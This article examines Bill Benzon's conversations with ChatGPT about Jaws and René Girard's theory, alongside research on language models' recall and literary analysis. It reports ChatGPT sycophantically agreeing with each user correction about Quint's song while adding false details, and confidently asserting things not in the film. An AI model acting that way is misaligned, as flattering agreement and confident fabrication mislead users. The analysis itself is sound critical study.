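# Bill Benzon's conversations with ChatGPT about Jaws and René Girard's theory of desire and sacrifice

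## Girard's theory and Benzon's own reading of Jaws

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American literary critic Bill Benzon asked it to interpret Steven Spielberg's film *Jaws* (1975) using the ideas of René Girard, a French theorist of imitation and sacrifice. He published the conversation in the web magazine *3 Quarks Daily*. The magazine had published his own Girardian reading of the film ten months earlier, so ChatGPT's interpretation could be compared with his. He tried again in January 2023, asking in a different way, and drew on the conversations in essays up to 2026. The conversations bear on whether recalling a film, applying a theory that someone else has named, and thinking of the theory in the first place are one ability or several.

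By his own account, Benzon took a BA in philosophy and an MA in humanities at Johns Hopkins, then a PhD in English at the State University of New York at Buffalo (1973–78), where he joined the research group of the computational linguist David Hays. He never studied with Girard and describes himself as "hardly a Girardian", but he encountered Girard's ideas at both universities. In *GOAT Literary Critics* (2024), he recalls that Girard was the first professor he heard lecture at Hopkins, in the autumn of 1965, and that he thought the lecture was crazy. The next spring, Girard spoke on mimetic desire in one of his classes. Benzon writes in *Rene Girard* (2013) that he read *Violence and the Sacred*, Girard's book on sacrifice, at Buffalo.

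At the time, ChatGPT processed only text, so it had never watched *Jaws* and could draw only on writing about the film. OpenAI had built it from a language model in the GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trainers also ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train the system towards replies that people preferred. ChatGPT composed each reply piece by piece, as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

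In December, Benzon asked ChatGPT about the film, then about Girard, and only then asked it to apply the theory to the film. In this staged session, the conversation already contained summaries of the plot and the theory when ChatGPT began to put them together. In January, as he explains in *Second Time Around* (2023), he opened the single-prompt session with one prompt that named the film, Girard and the two concepts he wanted ChatGPT to use.

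ChatGPT also let users regenerate a reply by having it answer the same prompt again. The new answer would differ because the program samples its words from a range of likely ones. Benzon sometimes used this feature, and in *ChatGPT gives a Girardian Reading of AI* (2022), a similar exercise on another Spielberg film, he marked where he had. In the single-prompt session he collected four answers to the same prompt. Three identified the shark as the sacrificial victim, and one identified Quint, the shark hunter. OpenAI listed this variability among ChatGPT's known limitations, along with its tendency to write plausible but wrong answers. Any one transcript is therefore one of many that the same prompts could have produced, and a good or bad sentence in it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT could generally do.

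### Mimetic desire, crisis and victim

Girard (1923–2015) trained in Paris as a medievalist and emigrated to the United States in 1947. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard (1923—2015)*, he found his subject when he had to teach great European novels that he hardly knew. He came to think that the characters in them seldom want things on their own account and instead want what someone else wants. His term for a desire acquired by imitating another person's desire is mimetic desire, and the person imitated is the model. Mimetic desire always involves someone who desires, a model, and an object. Don Quixote, for example, wants to be a knight errant because he has read about his model, Amadis of Gaul, a hero of romance.

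Imitating Amadis can't lead to a quarrel, because he exists only in books. But when imitator and model live in the same world and try to get the same thing, the model also becomes an obstacle, or a "model-obstacle", as Paul Gifford puts it in *René Girard and Mimetic Theory*. Soon each is an obstacle to the other, and the two are rivals.

Benzon's example, in *Crisis in Shark City* (2022), the first version of his essay on *Jaws*, comes from Alfred Hitchcock's *To Catch a Thief*. Cary Grant plays John Robie, a retired burglar on the French Riviera. Danielle, the daughter of an old comrade, flirts with him on a swimming raft. Frances, a young heiress, swims out, sees the flirtation and decides to pursue Robie herself. Frances has the desire, Danielle is the model, Robie is the object, and the two women are now rivals. (Danielle is an imitator too, it turns out: she has been committing burglaries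 in Robie's old style.)

In Girard's theory, desire is mimetic only when one person wants something first and another copies that desire. If Danielle were not on the raft, Frances might still want Robie, but her desire would not be mimetic. People at a beach who all go swimming because the day is hot have similar desires, but these are not mimetic because no one is copying anyone else.

Girard thought that rivalry spreads. In an interview that Benzon quotes, Girard describes two people who want the same thing. A third person copies their desire, then others do, faster and faster, until the whole community is involved and the differences between its members collapse. This state is a mimetic crisis. By then the object can disappear and people will keep fighting, because they have become obsessed with each other.

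Imitation also ends the crisis. People copy each other's hostility just as they copy each other's desires, and more and more of them blame one person for all the trouble. They kill him or drive him out. The peace that follows seems to prove that he was guilty. He is the sacrificial victim, or scapegoat, and the same community may later worship him as its saviour. Girard took ritual sacrifice to be a re-enactment of such killings, with animals eventually replacing the human victims.

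The victim did not cause the crisis, or did so no more than anyone else, and the mechanism works only if nobody realizes this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Girard's favourite illustration, the myth in which Oedipus has killed his father and married his mother, and Thebes has a plague until he leaves. Girard reads the myth as the account of a city that blamed one man for its troubles and recorded its accusation as fact.

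A scapegoat therefore needs a community that turns on him and is reconciled by his death. Dying for one's friends is a sacrifice in ordinary English, but it does not meet this condition. Gifford notes that Girard later remarked that the same word covers archaic ritual and altruistic self-giving, which he considered opposites.

### What happens in the film

Amity is an island resort that depends on summer visitors. A shark the audience does not yet see kills a young woman swimming at night. The police chief, Martin Brody, wants to close the beaches, but the mayor and his business associates overrule him. The shark next kills a boy, Alex Kintner, in daylight. When people at a public meeting protest a closure, the mayor calms them by promising it will last only 24 hours. The boy's mother offers $3,000 for the shark. Quint, a solitary local shark hunter who seems to like nobody, says he will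 kill it for $10,000.

The reward draws islanders and outsiders to the pier, where they fight for parking and crowd into boats. In the published script, their gear includes crossbows and slingshots. Someone catches a large tiger shark, and the town rejoices. The hunters and local dignitaries jostle for places in a photograph beside it, but there isn't room for everyone. Matt Hooper, a visiting oceanographer, thinks the shark is too small, and when he and Brody cut it open that night, they find no human remains and know it is the wrong one. They go out in Hooper's boat and find a local fisherman dead in the wreck of his own. The mayor keeps the beach open for the Fourth of July anyway. Bathers stay out of the water until he coaxes some friends in, and then others follow. After the shark kills a fourth person, Brody makes the mayor hire Quint.

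The rest of the film takes place at sea, with Brody, Hooper and Quint aboard Quint's boat, the *Orca*. On the first evening the men compare scars, and Quint tells them he served on the USS *Indianapolis*, which delivered the Hiroshima bomb and was sunk by a Japanese submarine on its way back. He says 1,100 men went into the water, sharks attacked them over five days, and 316 came out. The next day, Quint smashes the radio when Brody tries to call for help. The engine fails, and Hooper goes down in a cage, which the shark wrecks. The shark then charges the stern, and Quint slides into its mouth. Brody kills the shark, Hooper surfaces, and the two paddle for shore. The closing credits run over a shot of a deserted beach, with two small figures in the distance.

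### Why Quint has to die

Benzon began by asking why Quint had to die, which led him to think of Girard. He worked out an answer in blog posts during February 2022 and published the finished version, "Shark City Sacrifice", at the end of the month.

Benzon begins by dividing the film into two very different halves, a first that is full of people and a second that is nearly empty of them. The four people the shark kills in the first half appear only as victims. Quint is on screen almost continuously in the second half, and the audience has come to know him by the time he dies in the film's longest and bloodiest attack.

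Nothing about a shark hunt makes Quint's death necessary. A hunt calls for skill and determination, but not obsession, and it can succeed without anyone dying. If his death is still right for the film, as Benzon thinks it is, the reason must be something other than cause and effect. Benzon calls it myth-logic, the symbolic connections that make an event in a story fitting. One such connection involves the viewer's anger. Benzon got angry each time the mayor refused to close the beaches, and so did the people in half a dozen first-viewing videos he watched on YouTube. Then the mayor drops out of the film. Perhaps the anger is balanced by Quint's obsession, which is frightening and puts all three men in danger. Benzon even wonders whether the sacrifice of Quint redeems the mayor's indifference to human life, though he says this may be going too far.

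Benzon uses Girard's theory to read the scramble on the pier as a mimetic crisis that changes what the shark is. At first it is only a big, nasty animal. After the frenzy, the photographs and the national news, the town and the shark have merged into a single creature in the minds of the characters and the audience. Benzon calls this creature Shark City, after Brody's remark to the mayor that he is "the mayor of Shark City". Quint's speech about the *Indianapolis* repeats the image, with men and sharks mixed in the same water. The speech also opens and closes with the bomb, which takes the story well beyond a resort town's troubles.

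Quint has a formal agreement with the town and an unspoken one with the other two men, and he breaks both when he smashes the radio. He now answers only to himself and is no longer Amity's agent. Benzon concludes that if the town and the shark are one being, and Quint has put himself outside the town, then the shark that kills him is acting for the town and Quint is the scapegoat. With his death and the shark's, Shark City becomes Amity again.

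Benzon's reading depends almost entirely on the merger of town and shark. Without it, Quint's death is only a shark killing a man who hunts sharks. The evidence for the merger is a line of dialogue and an interpretation of the crowd scenes, which fit Girard's theory a little less well than they first appear to. The $3,000 reward gives every hunter on the pier a reason to be there that doesn't depend on the other hunters. The photograph is better evidence, since a place in it is worth having largely because other people want one. The plainest imitation in the film is probably on the Fourth of July, when bathers follow the mayor's friends into the sea. Benzon describes this moment without calling it mimetic. The bathers have models, but they aren't rivals, since one person's swim doesn't prevent another's.

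### Whether Amity turns on him

The film fits the second condition less well. The townspeople never turn on Quint. They may not like him, but nobody blames him for the deaths, and the town is paying him to prevent more. The film doesn't show his death reconciling anyone either, and it ends before the people ashore learn of it. Benzon himself insists that there is no celebration at the end, disagreeing with the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, who wrote in 1979 of the film's ritual celebration of a renewed social order. The water is safe because the shark is dead, and it would be just as safe if Quint had survived. In the abstract of his 2023 working paper, *Steven Spielberg's Jaws*, Benzon writes that Quint's death "allows order to be restored", but the film doesn't show that connection.

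The tiger shark arguably fits the role of scapegoat better. It killed none of the victims, but the town believes it guilty, and its death briefly brings everyone together in good humour. Benzon partly recognises this, since he calls the scene a parody of the triumph missing from the ending, but he doesn't consider the tiger shark as a possible scapegoat.

Benzon's reply about Quint begins with the claim that the Girardian situation in *Jaws* is "somewhat disguised, as these things tend to be". Girard would support him up to a point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Girard held that later tellings of a myth tone down the killing, so that a victim who drowned becomes someone who went to live at the bottom of the sea. Having a shark kill Quint, instead of his neighbours, could be the same kind of change. But such myths chiefly hide the victim's innocence, and they state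 the accusation openly, as the Oedipus story does. Amity has no accusation against Quint. Moreover, if disguise can explain away a missing mob, it can explain away nearly anything. The economist Tyler Cowen, an admirer of Girard whom Benzon quotes in *GOAT Literary Critics*, counts excessive claims to universal mechanisms among Girard's weaknesses.

The other part of the reply concerns the ending, which Benzon thinks the film cuts short for good reason. If it ran for five more minutes, the town would surely treat Brody and Hooper as heroes, and Brody would have to decide what to say about the radio and about Quint's humiliating death. Benzon argues in *Crisis in Shark City* that this is best left unsaid, and that it is enough for the audience to know. This seems right as an account of why the film stops where it does, but as a defence of the scapegoat reading it replaces the community of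 Amity with the film's audience. A reader who commented on the post similarly suggested that the anger at the mayor passes to Quint once he holds Brody hostage to his revenge. Viewers might well turn on Quint, but they have no mimetic crisis of their own for his death to resolve.

Benzon was not fully satisfied either. In *Steven Spielberg's Jaws @3QD* (2022), posted on 28 February to announce the finished essay, he concedes that *Jaws* contains no explicit religious ritual and that he is reading it as if it did. He says that critics do this all the time and that the film's pattern presumably authorizes it: the film has two distinct parts, and in the second a shark kills Quint, an obsessive shark hunter. The film clearly has this pattern, but the town of Amity figures in it only as the setting of the first part. For Quint to be a Girardian scapegoat, the town would have to do something to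 him.

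## What ChatGPT could recall of the film

ChatGPT could draw only on writing about *Jaws*, so Benzon began the staged session with the film alone to find out what ChatGPT could recall before he brought in Girard.

ChatGPT correctly recalled the central conflict, in which Brody wants to close the beaches and the mayor wants to keep them open. It mistakenly said that Quint harpoons barrels into the shark to track it, when he wants their buoyancy to force the shark to the surface. This is a small mistake, since a floating barrel also shows where the shark is. Miyamoto (2020), in *The Hero's Journey Breakdown*, an article for screenwriters, likewise writes that the men try to "mark" the shark with barrels, though he also explains what the barrels are for. ChatGPT made a larger mistake when it added a triumphant return to shore.

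The single-prompt session produced worse errors, and Benzon let them pass. In one of the four answers in *Second Time Around*, ChatGPT writes that Brody and Hooper "initially resist the idea of a killer shark", but in the film it is the mayor who resists. The same answer says that Quint sacrifices himself to save the others, but Quint doesn't choose to die. Benzon repeats the claim about Quint in his comment without objecting (and calls Hooper "Cooper"). Both errors suit a Girardian reading, which requires people who acquire a desire and somebody who is sacrificed, and ChatGPT made them while answering a request for those ideas. This is a good argument for the slower, staged session, because the theory can't have caused an error that appears before anyone has mentioned Girard.

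### Quint's war service

The audience learns about Quint's past mainly from his speech about the *Indianapolis*. When Benzon asked about Quint's background, ChatGPT replied that the film reveals little about it. When he asked whether Quint was ever in the Navy, it said there was no mention of it. About an hour later, he asked what happened to Quint in World War II, and ChatGPT described the *Indianapolis*, though the details changed when Benzon regenerated the answer.

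ChatGPT almost certainly had information about the speech when Benzon asked about the Navy, though it failed to produce it. Its training had ended before the conversation began, and his later question about World War II didn't give away the ship's name. Someone who had stopped after the Navy question would have concluded that ChatGPT had no information about the speech.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens by testing 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. Then they asked for the fact without the passage in four ways, varying the phrasing and the direction. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the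 Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent of them without reasoning first. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly.

By this standard, ChatGPT had probably stored the fact of Quint's war service but could not reliably recall it. The comparison is loose, because Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to every question, and a single reply about the Navy doesn't establish how often ChatGPT would have got it wrong. The earlier reply may also have contributed. ChatGPT continues the whole conversation, which already included the statement that little is revealed about Quint, and a denial that he had been in the Navy followed naturally from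 that. This kind of failure is awkward for a user because ChatGPT made a false statement about the film, in the same tone as its true ones, instead of replying that it had no information.

### The song about bow-legged women

Asking again had brought out something true about the *Indianapolis*, but it did not in a session on 4 January 2023, which Benzon published as *ChatGPT offers several interpretations of Jaws* (2023). He asked for a feminist interpretation and then asked about Quint's attitude to women, mentioning the song Quint sings about bow-legged women. ChatGPT wrongly replied that this was "Show Me the Way to Go Home", and that its lyrics refer to bow-legged women and knock-kneed men.

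Benzon objected that "Show Me the Way to Go Home" is a different song, which the three men sing together when they are drunk. ChatGPT agreed. It then said that the bow-legged women are mentioned in a song that plays over a montage of the shark hunting and that no character sings. Benzon insisted that Quint sings it. ChatGPT agreed again, called the song "Farewell and Amen", and said it was written for the film. When Benzon said he believed the song was traditional, ChatGPT described it as a traditional shanty that a number of artists had recorded.

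Benzon then asked whether "Goodbye, Farewell, and Amen" was the last episode of the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*, and ChatGPT confirmed that it was. He points out in a note that a character in another episode sings about bow-legged women, which might explain how the title got into the conversation. This is only a guess, but a system that puts together words that have occurred near each other could make that connection.

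What ChatGPT got right about the song after each correction had come from Benzon, and what it added was wrong or doubtful. When asked about the *Indianapolis*, by contrast, ChatGPT supplied a true and specific fact that wasn't in the question. Its agreement about the song isn't good evidence that Benzon was right, because it would quite possibly have agreed with him either way. OpenAI had trained it towards replies that people preferred, and people tend to like being agreed with. Benzon ends by admitting that he isn't sure about the song, and in one prompt he quotes the line as "Here's to bow-legged women", which sounds more like a toast.

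### The invented homecoming

ChatGPT's account of *Jaws* includes a triumphant return that isn't in the film, which ends with Brody and Hooper paddling towards an empty beach. In his 2022 article on *Jaws*, Benzon had noted the same mistake in Christopher Booker's *The Seven Basic Plots*, where "the community comes together in jubilation" after the shark's death. Booker's theory calls for such an ending. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he claims that every plot, from "overcoming the monster" to "rebirth", is a variation on one basic drama, and he retells everything from *Beowulf* to *Jaws* to prove it.

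Benzon thought ChatGPT might have filled in a familiar story pattern, in which the heroes kill the monster and come home to be celebrated. He also considered that it might have copied the error from something on the web.

Booker's mistake fits either explanation. It suggests that the pattern is strong enough to mislead someone who could have checked the film. But readers have also copied Booker's summary onto the web, so it could have been in OpenAI's training text. Other sources are possible too. Miyamoto writes that it is "a sure bet that they will be welcomed back as heroes", and Shmoop's study guide *Hero's Journey* has the men reach Amity "presumably bringing the triumphant news".

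Both writers fit the film to the hero's journey, a scheme derived from the mythologist Joseph Campbell that ends with the hero bringing something of value back to his community. The film ends before any homecoming, so they add one, using "sure bet" and "presumably" to mark it as a guess. ChatGPT may have copied somebody else's guess from a page like these and left out the "presumably". Or it may have added the homecoming itself, having learned the pattern from many texts, perhaps including these.

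The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT would have written the same sentence under each. ChatGPT gave no sources, and asking it why it had written something would only have produced more text that sounded plausible. Distinguishing the explanations would require testing it on a story that nobody has written about online.

### Stories that nobody has discussed

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, ran a test of this kind at Columbia University. They recruited nine skilled writers, seven of whom had been published, and collected 25 of their short stories, none of which had appeared online. The language models GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each summarised every story. Unlike ChatGPT with *Jaws*, the models were given the text, but they could not have drawn on an existing summary or interpretation of it. The writers then rated the summaries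 of their own stories on a four-point scale for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis.

Faithfulness got the lowest scores. The writers rated 44 percent of GPT-4's summaries as entirely correct, against 30 percent of Claude's and 8 percent of Llama's. (These figures exclude two stories that Claude refused to summarise, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.) For analysis, 56 percent of GPT-4's summaries got full marks, and one writer said that a summary contained analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, and found 104 unsupported interpretations across the three models and the same number of factual errors. Most of the factual errors were about what characters did or felt.

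Several of these errors resemble the homecoming in *Jaws*. One writer complained that a summary had turned a contemplative ending into a contented one. In another story, the narrator dies on a mountain, which the text conveys by describing the cold settling into him. In a summary of that story, he decides to stay at the summit. Subbiah and colleagues also found that the models sometimes gave characters conventional relationships that differed from those in the story. None of these mistakes could have come from a web page about the story. Models can therefore fill in a conventional version without copying it, which makes this explanation of the homecoming more credible, but copying is still possible with a film as famous as *Jaws*.

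The researchers used the models in December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after Benzon's sessions. Young (2026), in *Can AI Understand Literature?*, reports that the study won a best paper award for 2025, and quotes its lead author, Melanie Subbiah, describing a reliable analysis from even the best model as "essentially a coin flip". That description applies to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Nobody seems to have repeated the writers' test with newer models, so it is unclear how reliable they are. A smaller check with non-fiction suggests that errors persist. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the researchers gave five recent models the text of their own unpublished paper, asked each for an abstract, and compared every claim with the paper. They found enough mistakes to list in a table.

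### Watching the film

In 2022 Benzon remarked that no AI system could view a feature film and summarise it. The part about viewing is now out of date. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, gave models four-option multiple-choice questions about 61 complete films, mostly from the studio era. The questions covered topics such as plot, character, setting and symbolism, and guessing would score 25 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, processed whole films with their sound and got 61.1 percent right. People who had watched the films scored 82 percent on a sample of ten.

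Much of what the model gained came from the sound. It scored 39.3 percent with 256 silent frames from each film and 48.1 percent with only a transcript of the dialogue. It did nearly as well as with the full film (58.9 percent) using its own written descriptions of the picture and sound in successive clips, each about a minute long. So not having seen a film needn't be a great handicap for a model that can read a thorough enough account of it. In 2022, ChatGPT had no such account of *Jaws* to read and had to rely on what it had retained from training.

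How thorough the account must be depends on the question. *LF-VideoQA* (2026) asks for full written answers about what characters in long videos think and intend, and scores them from 0 to 1, with deductions for omissions and mistakes. The model Qwen3.8 scored 0.544 with the screenplay but only 0.175 with the subtitles, which don't describe what people do. The best system that had only written captions of the pictures scored 0.071.

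None of these scores measures how well a model summarizes a film. *CineSubBench* (2026) has models write a film's plot, but from subtitles. Models have also improved quickly on long video. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) reports that entrants in a contest on videos of an hour or more improved markedly within a year, although the videos were walking tours and the test had only 59 questions. Bamman and colleagues ran their main test on smaller models, so 61 percent is better taken as a minimum for 2026 than as a maximum.

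The researchers tested three of the largest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without showing them the films. Given only a title and a year, as ChatGPT had been with *Jaws*, each model answered about 40 percent of the original questions correctly. The researchers then removed questions until all three scored no better than chance. They had to remove more of the questions about symbolism and the portrayal of social groups, which people often discuss in writing, than of the questions that depend on a particular image. ChatGPT's knowledge of *Jaws* was uneven in a similar way. On 4 January 2023 it could discuss Ellen Brody's passive role as the police chief's wife but couldn't identify Quint's song about bow-legged women.

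## How ChatGPT applied mimetic desire and sacrifice

In a later blog post, *Intelligence, A.I. and analogy* (2024), Benzon writes that much literary interpretation, including the task he set ChatGPT, works by analogy. A theory describes a general pattern of human behaviour, and the critic looks for events in the story that match it. Psychoanalysis supplies patterns from people's personal lives, Marxism from class and the economy, and Girard from imitation and sacrifice. Benzon adds that an interpretive question like this has more than one answer, and that his own was more sophisticated than ChatGPT's.

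A Girardian reading of Jaws can be wrong, because each part of Girard's pattern, from the model whose desires others imitate to the community that turns on its victim, needs a counterpart in the film. A critic can misdescribe the film or pick an event that doesn't match the theory.

ChatGPT could find a resemblance between almost any two things, so it matters how well each of its claims about *Jaws* fits both Girard's concepts and the film. In the same post, Benzon describes giving it ten pairs to explain, including a kitten and a bicycle, and a Tolstoy novel and a MiG fighter jet. It explained all of them easily, saying, for example, that a kitten and a bicycle both need regular care. When he asked which pair made the most sense, it replied that this depends on one's perspective.

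| ChatGPT's claim | Session | Does it fit Girard's concept? | Is it true of the film? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The townspeople want the safety that Brody can provide | Staged | No. Brody is a protector, not a model | Doubtful. The town resists his advice |
| The shark desires human flesh | Staged | No. Hunger imitates nobody | Yes |
| Bathers want to swim because others do, and they compete | Single-prompt | Yes, if both parts are true | Half. They follow each other in, but they aren't rivals |
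| Quint is the model for Brody and Hooper | Single-prompt | Yes, if they copy him | No. They are after the shark before he joins them |
| The three men share a desire to kill the shark | Single-prompt | No. Nobody copies anybody | Yes |
| The shark is the scapegoat | Single-prompt | Partly. The town turns on it, but it is guilty | Partly. The townspeople don't kill it together |
| Quint is the victim because the town chose him for the hunt | Staged, after Benzon suggested Quint | No. The town doesn't blame him | Yes, the town hires him and he dies |
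| Quint sacrifices himself to save the others | Single-prompt | No. Self-sacrifice is a different idea | No |

### Desire without a model

In the staged session, Benzon asked how mimetic desire works in *Jaws*. ChatGPT began with an acceptable definition, that people often base their desires on the desires of others. It then wrote that the townspeople's desire for safety is mimetic because they base it on Brody's ability to provide it. This doesn't fit the definition, which requires them to base their desire on Brody's desire. Someone with a toothache wants what a dentist can provide, but isn't imitating the dentist. Benzon calls this part of the answer reasonable, which seems generous. ChatGPT's claim also isn't very accurate about the film, since the people of Amity protest when Brody tries to protect them by closing the beaches.

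Benzon did object to ChatGPT's second example of mimetic desire, the shark's "insatiable hunger", pointing out that hunger isn't mimetic on the face of it. The Raven Foundation's *Mimetic Theory Glossary* defines desire as something that only humans have and that instinct doesn't direct towards a satisfying object. The shark's hunger fits neither part of this definition, since a shark isn't human and its appetite for swimmers is clearly instinctive.

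Benzon writes in his *3 Quarks Daily* article that ChatGPT should have used the reward and the photograph with the tiger shark. The photograph in particular would have given it an example of both imitation and rivalry.

Benzon decided not to pursue the matter and moved on to the topic of sacrifice. He was happy that ChatGPT seemed to have some idea of where to look in the film and what to look for. In the article, he described it as being in the right region of conceptual "space". That description is fair and modest. Hunger and desire have similar meanings in ordinary language, so an answer can be in the right region and still miss the distinction on which the theory depends.

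The four answers in the single-prompt session were no more reliable, but two of them came closer. In the first, ChatGPT defined mimetic desire but didn't apply it to the film. In the second, it wrote that the townspeople want to swim because others want to. This is true of the Fourth of July scene, in which bathers go into the water after the mayor's friends, but ChatGPT didn't mention the scene, and its claim would fit any film with a crowded beach. It added that people "try to outdo each other in their enjoyment of the beach", which nobody in *Jaws* does. ChatGPT seems to have added this rivalry because imitation leads to rivalry in Girard's theory.

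In the third answer, Quint "serves as a model for the other characters' desire to catch the shark". This is the only answer in which ChatGPT names a model, and it has the right structure, with Brody and Hooper as the ones who desire, Quint as the model, and the shark as the object. But the film doesn't support this reading. Brody wants to stop the shark because it is killing people, and he and Hooper go out at night to look for it before he makes the mayor hire Quint.

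ChatGPT began the fourth answer by explaining that mimetic desire leads to rivalry, but contradicted this with its example, a shared desire to kill the shark that "creates a bond among the men". Benzon noticed that the shark had become the object of "a rather perverse desire", but he didn't mention the contradiction. The example fits a different part of Girard's theory, the end of the crisis, when the community has found its victim and unites in wanting to destroy it.

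### The shark or Quint

ChatGPT called the shark the scapegoat in three of its four answers in the single-prompt session. But a scapegoat is wrongly blamed, and the shark really has killed several people. The reading is appealing because the town fears and hates the shark and is safe once it is dead.

A second difficulty is that a scapegoat must be both part of the community and distinct from it, according to EBSCO's *Violence and the Sacred by René Girard*, a summary of Girard's book. The shark is not part of Amity, unless one accepts Benzon's argument that the town and the shark have merged. Girard also took sacrificial animals to be substitutes for human victims, which the shark is not.

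ChatGPT could have made a better case that the shark is a scapegoat. The shark is guilty of the deaths, but it was the mayor who kept the beaches open. If Amity forgets his part once the shark is dead, the shark has taken the blame for his decision. In the fourth answer, ChatGPT called the shark a scapegoat for "the tensions and conflicts within the community", which could begin this argument, but it didn't identify any. In the second, it said the townspeople "come together to hunt and kill" the shark, but the shark they come together over is the tiger shark, which ChatGPT never mentioned in these answers.

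In the staged session, Benzon himself suggested that Quint might be the victim. ChatGPT accepted the suggestion and argued that the community had chosen Quint to hunt the shark. But Amity picks Quint for his skill and hopes he comes back with a dead shark, which is quite different from choosing a victim to blame. Someone who dies doing dangerous work they were hired for, such as a firefighter, is not a scapegoat for that reason alone.

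ChatGPT's version lacks Benzon's merger of town and shark, and nothing else in it connects the people who hired Quint with the animal that killed him. The merger may be the weakest part of Benzon's reading, but he saw that he needed such a connection. ChatGPT's agreement is weak support for his reading, since it was just as ready to agree with him about the song.

In January, ChatGPT proposed Quint without any suggestion from Benzon, writing that he "ultimately sacrifices himself in order to save the others and kill the shark". Benzon had chosen the same character, but ChatGPT used the ordinary meaning of "sacrifice" rather than Girard's and misdescribed Quint's death to match.

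All four January answers end the discussion of sacrifice in nearly the same words. The death restores "a sense of safety and security to the community", "peace and order to the community", "order to the community", or "order and harmony to the community". The wording hardly changes when the victim is Quint instead of the shark, so it probably comes from descriptions of Girard's theory rather than from *Jaws*. Benzon had similarly called ChatGPT's near-identical sentences and hedging paragraphs formulaic in December.

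### Whether the staging helped

In *Intelligence, A.I. and analogy*, Benzon writes that ChatGPT "didn't do so well" in the single-prompt session and "needed my prompting to get it through the exercise". His earlier assessment, in *Second Time Around*, was less severe. He called the first answer "thin" on the film but the second "much better", and his comments on the other two answers mostly describe how they differ. He may have misremembered the session when he gave the later verdict, because he dates the repetition to "a year later, in January of 2023", when it was only weeks after the original.

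By Girard's definitions, the staged session wasn't clearly better than the single-prompt one. Neither of its examples of mimetic desire fits, whereas the bathers in the single-prompt session are at least imitating each other. The staged session did better on sacrifice, because its account of Quint was true to the film, but Benzon chose Quint. Benzon's guidance split the work into steps and also gave ChatGPT some of his own ideas, so if the staged answers were better, either could be the reason.

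The samples are also far too few. Benzon compared one staged conversation with four answers to a single prompt, and those four differ from each other about as much as they differ from the staged answers. If ChatGPT gave a good answer half the time, whichever way he asked, he would still have had about a 16 percent chance of getting a good answer in the staged conversation and at most one good answer among the other four. A fair test would need dozens of conversations of each kind, with the same version of ChatGPT, the same ideas in the prompts, and a judge who didn't know which were which.

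Staging may help because it makes ChatGPT define the concepts before it uses them, but only if the definitions are right and ChatGPT sticks to them. In December, it defined mimetic desire correctly but still offered the shark's hunger as an example. Researchers can at least make sure the definitions are right by writing them themselves. For *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), researchers gave a language model a file describing 15 theories of criticism, including feminist, Marxist and psychoanalytic criticism, and had it use those theories to write about works of art.

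### Another film and other theories

On 24 December 2022, between the two sessions on *Jaws*, Benzon asked ChatGPT to apply Girard's ideas to Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). In the film, a robot boy, David, wants his adoptive mother, Monica, to love him. Tyler Cowen had just remarked on how Girardian the film was. Benzon again opened with a single prompt naming the film and both concepts, and he regenerated the answer once.

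The two answers in *ChatGPT gives a Girardian Reading of AI* have opposite strengths. In the first, ChatGPT called David's desire for love mimetic because his makers had programmed it into him, but programming is not imitation. It also described David as the focus of a family conflict and said that Monica gives him up when she has to choose between him and her own son. Getting rid of one member to settle a household's troubles is reasonably close to Girard's idea of sacrifice.

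ChatGPT handled mimetic desire better in the second answer. David sees that parents love other children and wants the same for himself, so the other children are his models. ChatGPT then defined Girardian sacrifice as "the act of giving up something of value", which is again the ordinary meaning, and claimed that David gives up his existence to save Monica from danger. This doesn't happen in the film; ChatGPT invented an act of self-sacrifice to fit the wrong definition. It made the same mistake about Quint three weeks later, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the word regularly caused errors.

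ChatGPT did better when Benzon asked about the Flesh Fair, a show where people destroy robots in front of a crowd. It connected the scene with the scapegoat mechanism and, in the regenerated answer, wrote that the crowds come because they see others enjoying the spectacle. The scene does contain a crowd, imitation and victims whom the crowd regards as outsiders. But Benzon had chosen the scene, and that choice already made most of the analogy visible.

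Benzon also asked ChatGPT for Marxist, psychoanalytic and feminist interpretations of *Jaws*, and published them without comment in *ChatGPT offers several interpretations of Jaws*. The psychoanalytic reading treats Brody's fear of water as a metaphor for his unconscious fears, and the feminist one concerns the small, passive part the film gives Ellen Brody. Both are plausible, if rather obvious. The Marxist reading is odder because, although it mentions the threat to the tourist industry, its main example of capitalist self-interest is Quint, who works for a fee on his own boat. It leaves out the mayor and his business associates, who risk people's lives to keep the summer trade.

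These answers show that ChatGPT could adopt the vocabulary of several theories. They are weaker evidence that it could apply them, because critics had been writing about the film in this way for decades. Rubey (1976), in the film magazine *Jump Cut*, treated the film's popularity as an expression of society's consciousness. ChatGPT could have put together a Marxist or feminist reading from criticism it had retained. It had probably seen much less about Girard and *Jaws*, and its answers include none of Benzon's own argument. The Girardian answers, despite their mistakes, are therefore a better test of whether it could match a theory to a film.

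### Tests of later language models

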